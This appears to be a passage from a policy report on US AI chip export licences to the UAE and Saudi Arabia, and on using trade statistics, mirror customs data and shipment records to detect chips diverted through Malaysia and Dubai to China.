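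On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce approved chip exports to G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows "both companies" to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports the figure as 35,000 each. Nvidia also uses "GB300" for a module that carries two of the processors, but the statement calls them chips, so the figure more naturally refers to processors.

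On that reading, each licence covers about 87,500 H100-equivalents, which are worth $1.9 billion and need 70 to 100 megawatts. G42's licence was for about a third of its share of a single year's quota. The published UAE licences total around 112,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025. The upper limits for Malaysia, where chips arrived without such publicity, were 670,000 to 1.2 million.

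The number of published licences is a minimum, because BIS keeps individual applications confidential and a company may choose not to announce an approval. But Microsoft described itself as one of the few companies to get licences for the UAE under the Biden administration, so the number of unpublished licences from those years was probably not very large.

Announcements and licences also serve different purposes. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the November approvals as a core part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy". Both sides of a diplomatic agreement have reasons to announce the largest number the plan might eventually reach, while an exporter applying for a licence has to specify chips it expects to ship.

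Neither the November statement nor the exemptions BIS later gave UAE buyers include Qatar, so there is no comparable public approval from which to estimate how many chips it has.

### Security conditions and the July 2026 rule

The government has described the conditions of the licences only in general terms. Under the November statement, G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still discussing these requirements with the companies when it announced the approvals, so a licence for 35,000 chips did not mean that delivery was imminent.

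Microsoft has given more detail about its own arrangements. Its binding agreement with G42, developed in consultation with both governments, covers cybersecurity, the physical protection of data centres, export controls, data protection and checks on customers' identities. The identity checks are meant to stop forbidden customers from using the chips remotely. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system based on auditing standards. The results are not public, so BIS should know much more than outsiders about where the licensed chips are.

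In July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for selected buyers in the UAE. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country out of two restricted groups and into one made up mostly of close American allies. Licence-free access to AI chips is limited to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) contrasts the narrower legal change with news reports that described AI hardware as licence-free for the UAE.

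The approved recipients are Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. A shipment is exempt from licensing only if the recipient and all end users are on the list. State-owned companies do not qualify as government agencies. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the two companies will have to reapply if they have not become US companies by then. Restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply to everyone.

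This was a large concession to the UAE, and it also made the public evidence worse. Until July 2026, G42's published licence gave an upper limit on its lawful imports. Since then, G42 has been able to import any number of chips without a new approval that might become public. American export declarations still cover goods that leave the United States, but not servers flown directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

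The US treated Saudi Arabia and Qatar differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the US rule of November 2026 restored the licence requirement for their country group.

### The first deliveries

G42's first chips arrived about six months after the licence. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* reports that Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, announced in early May 2026 that a first batch had been delivered. The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026) also reports the arrival of the first Nvidia shipments. The first batch could range from a few racks to most of the 35,000 chips.

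Microsoft had been using advanced AI chips in the UAE for some time before these, and by November 2025 it was running models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on its chips for customers there. Its 21,500 A100-equivalents are therefore the best-documented case in the Gulf of chips that a company had licensed, received and used.

In October 2026, Humain announced a new plan for 84 megawatts of computing power, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Humain used GB300s, 84 megawatts would power 30,000 to 42,000 chips, about the number in its licence. The plan may use the chips licensed in 2025, or it may need further approval. Either way, most of the new computing power would serve an American company, although it would be located in Saudi Arabia.

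### Stargate UAE and the Iran war

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster planned to cost $30 billion. Its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The cost per gigawatt is close to that of the New Carlisle site in the United States. That site's price includes the chips, so the $30 billion probably does too.

Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December 2026 that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts. The buildings were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before normal use. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes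 works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

The word "phase" can mislead. In May 2025 the Commerce Department used "Phase 1" for the 1-gigawatt data centre, but a photo caption in Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, calls the campus's first phase complete although only a fifth of that capacity has been built.

If G42 meant the chips that arrived in May for the two new buildings, many of them probably sat unused for months, but they may instead have gone straight into an older data centre. The 35,000 chips in G42's licence would use between a third and a half of the 200 megawatts, so filling the buildings would take more chips from G42 or its American partners. Neither G42 nor those partners have needed a licence for such chips since July.

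| Position in December 2026 | Announced | Licensed (published) | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: G42 | 5 GW campus, with partners; about 100,000 chips a year | 35,000 GB300s; no licence needed since July 2026 | First batch, by May 2026 | Unknown; first 200 MW of the campus in commissioning |
| UAE: Microsoft | $5.5 billion of further capital spending by 2029 | 81,900 A100-equivalents; no licence needed since July 2026 | At least 21,500 A100-equivalents | In use by November 2025 |
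| Saudi Arabia: Humain | Several hundred thousand chips over five years | 35,000 GB300s | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qatar | Unknown | No published approval | Unknown | Unknown |

National electricity figures are of little help for these sites. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand. That implies national demand of about 20 gigawatts, so the first 200 megawatts would add only 1 per cent. In Malaysia, by contrast, data centres already used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity.

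The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Such attacks can stop delivered chips from running without the chips leaving the country, although it is unclear how many of the machines in the damaged buildings were AI servers.

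In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt project, and four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and air defences. Two people briefed on the matter expected construction of the first phase to continue with some changes to protect it. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience.

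So far the war does not seem to have stopped construction of the first two buildings, which Khazna finished in the year they were due to open. Its effect on chip deliveries is harder to judge. G42's first batch arrived after the fighting began, and the six-month wait after its licence could be due to the war, the security conditions or Nvidia's order queue. Dispersing the later sites would make them harder to check from outside, and satellite images would show less of a hall inside a mountain.

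### Whether the trade figures match

If the deals of May 2025 had quickly led to deliveries, trade with the Gulf should have risen sharply. At the rule-of-thumb rate of 45 megawatts per $1 billion of servers, Stargate UAE needs about $4.4 billion of servers to fill its first 200 megawatts and about $22 billion to fill the whole gigawatt.

American exports recorded in 2025 were not on that scale. US Trade Numbers' *United Arab Emirates*, which uses Census Bureau data, puts computer exports to the UAE at $1.29 billion from January to August, up 28.7 per cent, or about $290 million, on the year. Exports of civilian aircraft and parts grew by about $1.3 billion in the same period.

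CalChamber's *Trading Partner Portal* lists a much larger total for a broader category, with $6.67 billion of "computer and electronic products" exported to the UAE in 2025. If all of these had been AI servers at Megaspeed's average price, they would have contained almost 200,000 AI chips. The approvals published that year cover only about 42,000 chips for the UAE, most of which did not start arriving until 2026, so phones and other electronics must make up most of the category. For Malaysia, there was no licence total to rule out the possibility that the whole category was AI servers.

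American exports to the UAE grew faster late in 2025. They totalled $31.4 billion for the year, up 16.2 per cent, according to *United Arab Emirates*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative. Subtracting the January to August figures leaves $11.7 billion for the last four months, about 27 per cent more than a year earlier. The timing fits the licence that Microsoft received in September. But the chips it covered were worth about $400 million, and exports over the four months rose by $2.5 billion, so other goods must account for most of the increase.

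USTR's *Saudi Arabia* reports that American goods exports to the country rose 7.2 per cent to $14.1 billion in 2025. The increase across all goods was $950 million, and Humain got its licence only six weeks before the end of the year.

Monthly totals of U.S. goods exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for 2026 do not show a surge either, according to FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (*U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to United Arab Emirates*, 2026; *U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

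| US exports of all goods ($ billion) | To the UAE | To Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2025 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| May 2026 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| June 2026 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| July 2026 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| August 2026 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| September 2026 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Exports to the UAE were unusually low in May 2026, when the ambassador announced the first chips, but the war may have hidden a delivery by reducing sales of other goods. Exports to Saudi Arabia in June were about $950 million above the average of the other four months, enough to buy roughly half the chips in Humain's licence. A few airliners would produce the same increase, and the series does not separate them from servers.

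The larger weakness of these figures is that they omit servers shipped directly from Taiwan, but Taiwan's trade with the region has also been small. National Chengchi University described it as still "limited" in 2024, when 18.5 per cent of Taiwan's exports went to the ASEAN countries. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, Taiwan Forge Strategic Partnership as Trade Surges 78%* reports figures from Taiwan's representative in Riyadh showing that Saudi imports from Taiwan grew by 33.4 per cent between 2020 and 2024. By comparison, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia grew by almost 90 per cent in 2025 alone.

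Saudi data give an upper limit on imports of AI servers from Taiwan. DataSaudi's *Taiwan*, a page from the Saudi economy ministry's statistics service, puts total imports from Taiwan in 2025 at 5.6 billion riyals, or about $1.5 billion. The category for boilers and machinery, which includes HS headings 8471 and 8473, came to 982 million riyals, or $262 million. If all of that had been spent on AI servers, it would have bought fewer than 8,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price. In August 2026 total imports from Taiwan were 566 million riyals, about a fifth above the monthly average for 2025. The largest categories that month were fuels and electrical machinery, so the data show no sign of a big delivery of servers.

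Saudi Arabia recorded much larger machinery imports from the United States, worth 21.6 billion riyals ($5.8 billion) in 2025, according to DataSaudi's *United States of America*. The total could include AI servers, but the category also covers turbines, pumps and oilfield equipment. In August 2026, imports of all goods from the United States were 6.0 billion riyals, slightly below the monthly average for the previous year.

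UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, republishes what national statistical offices report, so it is not an independent measurement. It helps by arranging both countries' records under the same six-digit codes. For the UAE, the most useful comparison would be between Taiwan's exports and Emirati imports under codes 8471.50 and 8471.80.

Nvidia's accounts are another possible check, since the region depends so heavily on one supplier. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf's plans as a huge bet on the company. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia assigned $1.3 billion of revenue to customers outside the United States, Taiwan and China, which is too little to include direct purchases by G42 on the scale announced in 2025. But G42 may buy finished racks from a server maker instead.

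The trade figures therefore fit the licences much better than they fit the announced deals. The published licences would have allowed modest deliveries in late 2025, which could easily go unnoticed in trade figures that also include aircraft and phones. The evidence is weaker for the second half of 2026, when approved buyers no longer needed licences and the first large buildings were nearly ready.

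### Dubai and the risk of diversion

Dubai is a natural place to look for diversion because its ports, airport and free zones handle goods for the whole region. Its traders were re-exporting computer hardware long before the chip controls. According to *United Arab Emirates*, a compilation of trade data, the country re-exported $369 million of computer parts in 2015 and $1.34 billion in 2019, when it ranked second in the world, far behind the United States at $20.8 billion. The category appears to match subheading 8473.30, under which customs often classifies accelerator boards. Since the series ends before the first AI chip controls, it is evidence only of an established trade that smugglers could use to move boards.

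BIS acknowledged the risk of diversion in the same rule that relaxed the controls. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the authorities there to prevent "illicit procurement networks" from using the country's transport links to divert goods. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in its new group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. Under the rule, a company that only buys the chips or handles them in transit does not need to be on the approved list, so a Dubai trader can take part in a shipment without prior approval as long as the final recipient and users have it.

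Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised the July 2026 decision, citing "reported concerns" that sensitive technology was being diverted to China. Earlier licences for G42 had been controversial partly because the company might serve Chinese customers by remote access.

The Emirati government presents its record as a reason for trust. In his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the ambassador said that the November licences reflected the confidence behind the two countries' work on technology and national security. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the July rule, it cited the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. In the rule, the bureau calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade but gives no figures for inspections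 or seizures. Both governments had an interest in defending the agreement, so their statements are weak evidence of how well the controls work.

The licensing system is stronger evidence against large-scale diversion, at least until July 2026. In Malaysia, a smuggler could buy chips through a local company that needed no licence and break US law only when re-exporting them, whereas importing H100s into Dubai without a licence was already a violation. An unlicensed trader could still bring in chips bought in Malaysia, but that would mean two illegal steps before the chips reached China. A licensed buyer had to report to BIS and risked losing access to future supplies, which would be a serious loss for G42 because it needs many more chips to fill its campus.

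With so few lawful importers, suspicious shipments would also be easier to spot. If company-level customs records showed AI servers going to an unknown Dubai trading firm in 2025, an investigator would have reason to ask who held the licence. National totals cannot be used for this check because they do not name the importer.

Saudi re-exports rose too, by 64.4 per cent in 2025 according to the Japanese bank MUFG. That is an increase of about $15 billion. All the chips in Humain's licence would be worth about an eighth of that, so the re-export total could not show whether anyone had re-exported them. The chips are also unlikely to have caused the increase, because Humain got its licence in the last six weeks of the year.

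Saudi and American records of their trade differ by far more than the value of those chips. Saudi Arabia recorded 78 billion riyals, or $20.8 billion, of imports from the United States in 2025, while the United States recorded $14.1 billion of exports to Saudi Arabia. Freight and insurance, which importers usually include in the value, would explain only part of the gap. Some of the rest is probably American goods that came through Dubai and that Saudi Arabia may still record as imports from the United States.

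## When two countries' records of the same trade disagree

Chinese customs records are a more direct check than electricity use, which can't show whether traders have sent a tenth or a fifth of Malaysia's AI chips on to China. When servers go from Malaysia to China, the exporter should declare them to Malaysian customs and the importer to Chinese customs, so the two countries' statistics should roughly match. If China has recorded many more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia has recorded leaving for China, someone may have hidden exports from the Malaysian authorities.

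Economists call these paired customs records mirror statistics. The basic calculation is:

Gap = importer's figure − exporter's figure × (1 + freight and insurance rate)

The adjustment is necessary because importing countries usually include transport and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries leave them out. Statisticians often assume that these add 6 to 10 per cent to the value of traded goods, but they add much less for AI servers, which are worth so much for their weight. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so air freight at $5 per kilogram would cost $650, or about 0.3 per cent of a $250,000 price.

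### How economists have used such gaps to study smuggling

In the best-known study of this kind, from 2004, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Clerical errors should be unrelated to tax rates, but the gaps were larger for products that China taxed more heavily. On average, each additional percentage point of tax went with about 3 per cent more missing imports. More of a product also went missing when similar products were taxed less, which suggested that some importers were filing goods under the wrong code.

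In that case, traders had a reason to deceive the importing country. Traders in AI chips have a reason to deceive the exporting country, as do traders in antiquities, which many countries forbid their citizens to export. Fisman and Wei studied the antiquities trade in 2009 by comparing American records of imported antiques and cultural property with the source countries' export records. The gap was larger for countries with more corruption, especially those rich in artefacts. As a control, they ran the same comparison for toys, which people have little reason to smuggle, and found no such pattern.

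Researchers also used the method after Western countries imposed trade sanctions on Russia in 2022. They looked for European goods that were recorded as exports to countries such as Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan but never appeared in those countries' import records.

The studies by Fisman and Wei are convincing because they cover many products or many countries, and the gaps are largest where smuggling is most profitable or easiest. A single gap for one product between two countries is weaker evidence because an ordinary difference in recording could produce it.

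### China's and Malaysia's figures for 2024 and 2025

According to Juniewicz, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even if freight and insurance added 10 per cent to Malaysia's figure, they would explain only $60 million of the $3.2 billion gap.

A resale profit would have a larger effect. Smuggled AI hardware can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If Malaysian exporters declared the manufacturer's price and Chinese importers declared twice that for the same machines, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would appear as $1.2 billion in China's records, which would still leave $2.6 billion unexplained.

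The gap is about 14 per cent of the roughly $23 billion of computer hardware that Taiwan sent to Malaysia over the same two years, so most of the imported servers could still be in Malaysia.

The number of chips a customs total represents depends on their price and model, which the total doesn't include. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes two involving H100s at a supplier's price of $25,000 per chip, and an order in China at a resale price of $50,000. A B200 also costs about $50,000, based on a price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server.

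| What the $3.2 billion bought | Price per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at the supplier's price | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| H100s at a Chinese resale price | $50,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| B200s at the manufacturer's price | $50,000 | 64,000 | 160,000 |

Doubling the price halves the number of chips. But at $50,000 per chip, the computing power could be 64,000 H100-equivalents if the higher price reflects a smuggler's profit, or 160,000 if it reflects a better chip. All three rows also assume that the whole gap consists of AI servers. Even the highest figure is about a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025.

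### Could Malaysian-made servers have gone through Hong Kong?

China records where its imports were made, while Malaysia records where its exports are going. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points to the same difference between Chinese and Taiwanese data. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry.

Suppose a factory in Johor sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells them to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. The gap between China's recorded imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports to China grows by the full value of the servers, even though everyone reported truthfully.

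Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. Supermicro's new production lines in Johor began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If a rack of ordinary servers costs $100,000, the gap would equal less than seven months of the plant's maximum output. This comparison only illustrates scale, since the plant may have sold little or nothing to Chinese buyers, and it opened too late to explain much of a gap in 2024.

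Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would help test this explanation. If they were well below $3 billion over the two years, the explanation could account for only part of the gap. If they were larger, the gap might not involve hidden exports at all. Some of the trade could still be illegal, since exporters need more than an accurate declaration of Hong Kong as the destination when a US licence is required to send an AI server there.

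The same recording rule can also make the gap understate diversion. A server made in Taiwan and sent on from Johor should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese, so it isn't counted in the $3.8 billion from Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. They attribute the difference to goods that travel through other countries. The ratio is so high partly because Taiwan sends few servers directly to China and partly because ordinary Taiwanese servers are lawfully sold through Hong Kong. Still, it means that servers diverted through Malaysia could be worth more than $3.2 billion, even if much of the gap between China's and Malaysia's records has an innocent explanation.

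### Goods in free zones and under other codes

Malaysia may not count goods that pass through a free zone without formally entering the country. In June 2026 Malaysian customs found 72 servers containing AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, waiting to leave the country, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Lawful cargo can take the same route. If China listed such servers under Malaysia, they would add to the gap between the two countries' records.

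However, a server that only passes through an airport keeps its country of origin, so a truthful Chinese importer would declare a server made in Taiwan as Taiwanese. Free-zone cargo can therefore explain the gap only if importers often wrongly named Malaysia as the origin, or if factories inside the zones made the servers and Malaysia left those exports out of its figures.

Classification differences are a more serious problem, as the mismatched Taiwanese and American figures for 2025 show. If Malaysian exporters filed servers as computer parts and Chinese importers filed the same machines as complete computers, comparing only the server figures would show a large gap even though no goods were missing.

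The remedy is to add up the trade recorded under all the computer codes on both sides, which cancels out an honest mistake between two of those codes but may not correct for a false description. Fortune reported that the exporters of the 72 servers had declared them as computer components, but that those behind another shipment, which Malaysia intercepted in October 2026, had declared their servers as electric components. Electrical goods have a separate chapter of the tariff, so that shipment would not have been counted under any computer code.

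### Ordinary servers and legal AI chips

Chinese companies can buy ordinary servers without restriction, and customs files them under the same code as AI servers. Nanos and colleagues try to separate the two by dividing the value of the trade by the number of units. For Malaysia and Indonesia, the result is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, more than the average for US server imports. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server $450,000, an average of $400,000 means nearly nine in ten units are AI servers.

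This test has a weakness, because one unit can be a whole rack. Forty ordinary servers at $10,000 each, mounted in a rack and declared as a single unit, would also be worth $400,000. Most of the trade is unlikely to have taken that form, but the average price alone can't rule it out. The average also rose sharply only in 2026, so it was lower in the years that Juniewicz studied, when a larger share of the servers may have been ordinary.

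AI servers could also have been legal, because China imported almost $18 billion of H20 hardware before the American ban of April to July 2025. Less than a fifth of that hardware, if China recorded it as Malaysian, would account for the whole $3.2 billion. Monthly figures would help test this, because lawful H20 shipments should have largely stopped during the ban. If server imports from Malaysia stayed high in those months, H20 shipments would be a poor explanation.

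Legal goods would explain why China's figure is high, but not why Malaysia's is low. The exporter of an ordinary server or a legal H20 server also has to file a declaration, and has no obvious reason to hide the sale. If the goods were legal, something else must explain Malaysia's low figure, such as a sale through Hong Kong or the two countries recording the goods under different codes. Those two explanations deserve the most attention, and public trade data can test both.

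Without such tests, the gap is moderate evidence that traders moved restricted chips from Malaysia to China. Smuggling would produce this pattern, and the amount is plausible given other evidence of a large black market. But the statistics don't identify the chips, the companies or the route. Even an accurate record of an AI server going from Johor to Shenzhen would not prove that its exporter lacked a licence.

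### Why Chinese customs would record smuggled chips

Smuggling can leave evidence in China's official statistics because Chinese customs officers don't enforce the American law it breaks. Epoch AI notes that selling controlled chips isn't illegal within China. An importer in Shenzhen can therefore truthfully declare a server with eight B200s without admitting to an offence under Chinese law.

An importer would also gain little by lying on the customs declaration. China charges no ordinary tariff on computers. The importer pays 13 per cent value-added tax but can usually deduct it from the tax due on its own sales if it has the customs paperwork. A false declaration would risk that deduction and expose the importer to prosecution in China. The published statistics don't name importers, so an accurate declaration doesn't reveal the buyer to American investigators.

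An exporter in Malaysia has more reason to hide a shipment to China than the buyer does. US law can apply to re-exports, and a declaration naming China could reach American investigators if Malaysia shared its records. The manufacturer might also stop supplying the exporter. Fisman and Wei used the same imbalance in their study of antiquities, where only the seller had a reason to hide the trade.

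China's records became less reliable when Beijing introduced its own restrictions on the H20 and later the H200. A buyer who ignored those restrictions would have a reason to deceive Chinese customs as well. If both the exporter and the importer misdescribe a shipment, the two countries' records will show no gap.

### Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Malaysian trade ministry announced that the export, transshipment and transit of US-origin high-performance AI chips would require a permit, effective immediately, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). These chips therefore need a permit when they pass through an airport free zone, even if Malaysia's trade statistics leave them out.

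The legal basis is Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. AI chips were not on the government's list of such goods, the Strategic Items List, but Section 12 is a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it applies when a trader knows or has reason to believe that someone may use the goods in connection with such weapons. The trader must then notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

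The ministry's announcement was broader than Section 12, which depends on what the trader knows or suspects. Under the announcement, all exports of the chips would need a permit, even if a company was sending them to a commercial cloud provider and might not suspect any connection with weapons. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an article by a Malaysian law firm, also describes the purpose as restricting chips that may be used in activities related to such weapons. After the announcement, the national news agency Bernama quoted a reaction that companies needed to know what to report and what would count as notification.

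The phrase "from the United States" was also unclear, because TSMC makes many of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and ordinary customs rules treat those chips as Taiwanese. The ministry presumably meant chips of American design or chips subject to US export controls, since otherwise the rule would have covered few of the servers that concerned US officials. According to The Sun, the ministry described the rule as a way to close regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List.

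### The permit rule as a before-and-after test

The rule makes it possible to check whether the gap is consistent with smuggling. If traders had been sending AI servers to China through Malaysia and the rule deterred them, China's recorded imports from Malaysia should have fallen after July 2025. Sales of ordinary servers through Hong Kong should have continued as before, because they needed no permit.

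The $3.2 billion averages $133 million a month, but it is a two-year total. Showing whether the gap narrowed after July 2025 would require monthly figures from both countries. The gap could also mislead, because the rule gave exporters a new reason to hide AI servers from Malaysian customs. Before the rule, a trader could declare an AI server for China without a Malaysian permit, even if the sale broke US law, so some of the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded may have been diverted chips. If traders responded to the rule by falsifying their declarations, the gap would widen even if the number of servers leaving Malaysia stayed the same.

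China's import figure is the better one to watch. Successful deterrence would reduce it, while better concealment in Malaysia would leave it unchanged.

Even a clear drop in China's imports would be hard to attribute to the rule, because American policy changed at almost the same time. The ban on H20 sales had increased demand for smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that traders smuggled more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. The United States then allowed H20 sales again, which seems to have initially reduced black-market demand. Smuggling might therefore have peaked before July and declined afterwards even if Malaysia had done nothing.

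Malaysia had also been under American pressure since at least March 2025, so some traders may have stopped using the country months before the permit rule. That would make the rule's effect look smaller than the effect of the whole crackdown.

Large shipments also make the monthly figures erratic. A delivery of 500 servers at $400,000 each is worth $200 million, one and a half times the average monthly gap. Only five and a half months of 2025 remained after the rule began, so one or two deliveries could change the result.

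Traders could also have moved to another country. China's imports from Malaysia would then fall while its imports from Indonesia or Thailand rose, and the total number of smuggled chips might not change. A good test would also track China's server imports from those countries and its imports from Malaysia of a product that needed no permit, such as hard drives. If server imports from Malaysia fell while the other two stayed level, the permit rule would be a likely cause.

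The evidence from 2026 suggests that the rule did not close the regional route. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for the year. This figure isn't comparable with Juniewicz's $3.2 billion, because it covers more countries and comes from a different method. It could also include some licensed chips. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since December 2025. At $34,000 each, these would be worth about $1.4 billion, or an eighth of the $11 billion.

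The shipments that Malaysia intercepted in 2026 are further evidence that traders were still trying to use the country. In the June case, a customs official said the exporters had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Customs could legally hold the servers because the rule required a permit to send them on to another Asian destination. But officials first had to discover what was in the boxes, since the declaration did not mention AI chips.

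### Malaysia's response

Malaysia does not appear to have replied directly to Juniewicz's comparison. Teoh reports that on 13 November 2026 the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported any of the imported chips and, if so, whether they had done so legally. Six days later a deputy minister told parliament that the government would work with customs and enforcement agencies to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

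The review could establish much more than outsiders can. Malaysian customs has the individual declarations behind the published totals, including descriptions, company names and destinations, and the trade ministry can compare them with its permits. Together, the two agencies could check how much of the missing trade went to Hong Kong or appeared under another code. This check would miss goods that an exporter declared falsely, so officials would also have to find out whether the servers companies imported are still in their data centres.

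## Shipment records and the case of Megaspeed

Researchers outside government can sometimes read individual customs declarations too. Data companies collect declarations that countries release or that leak, and sell access to banks, investigators and exporters looking for customers. A typical entry gives the date, the names of the exporter and importer, the HS code, the quantity, weight and value, and a description of the goods, which published statistics leave out. An investigator can use an entry to link a particular server to a company.

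Access to shipment records varies by country. Many data companies sell records from India, Vietnam and Indonesia, and journalists have also obtained Malaysian ones. The United States releases ship manifests but not aircraft manifests, and many AI servers travel by air. Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong generally keep company names confidential. Investigators therefore often see only one side of a trade. For example, Vietnam's records may show an export to Hong Kong, but investigators cannot obtain the matching import record.

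To find AI chips, analysts search the descriptions in shipment records for model names such as "H100", for Nvidia's part numbers, and for server models known to hold restricted chips. All of these searches produce false matches. "A100" can be the model number of an unrelated product, and manufacturers sell some server models with a choice of chips. The listed value and weight help analysts rule out false matches. An eight-chip H100 server should cost about $250,000 and weigh about 130 kilograms, so an entry for $3,000 and 20 kilograms must be something else.

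All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets NVIDIA GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) shows how such a search works. The group, which works from public sources, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. On one route, a Vietnamese electronics company sent batches of eight and sixteen A100s to a company in Hong Kong. The group linked the exporter to a Chinese company through a website address. That link is weaker evidence than the shipment record, because a shared website suggests a business connection but doesn't show who ordered the chips.

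### C4ADS's 50 shipments

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published a larger search on 9 September (C4ADS 2026). C4ADS combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers. In the trade data, it identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

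The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip H100 server. At $34,000 per chip, the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the 50 shipments would have held about 400 chips in total.

The Chinese records show that universities and research institutions there bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip, as part of much larger contracts. These purchases show that restricted chips reached users in China, but not how they got there. The purchases and the shipment data overlap by only six months, so it would be difficult to match a particular export to a particular purchase.

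For an earlier New York Times investigation, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents. It also analyzed trade records and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips.

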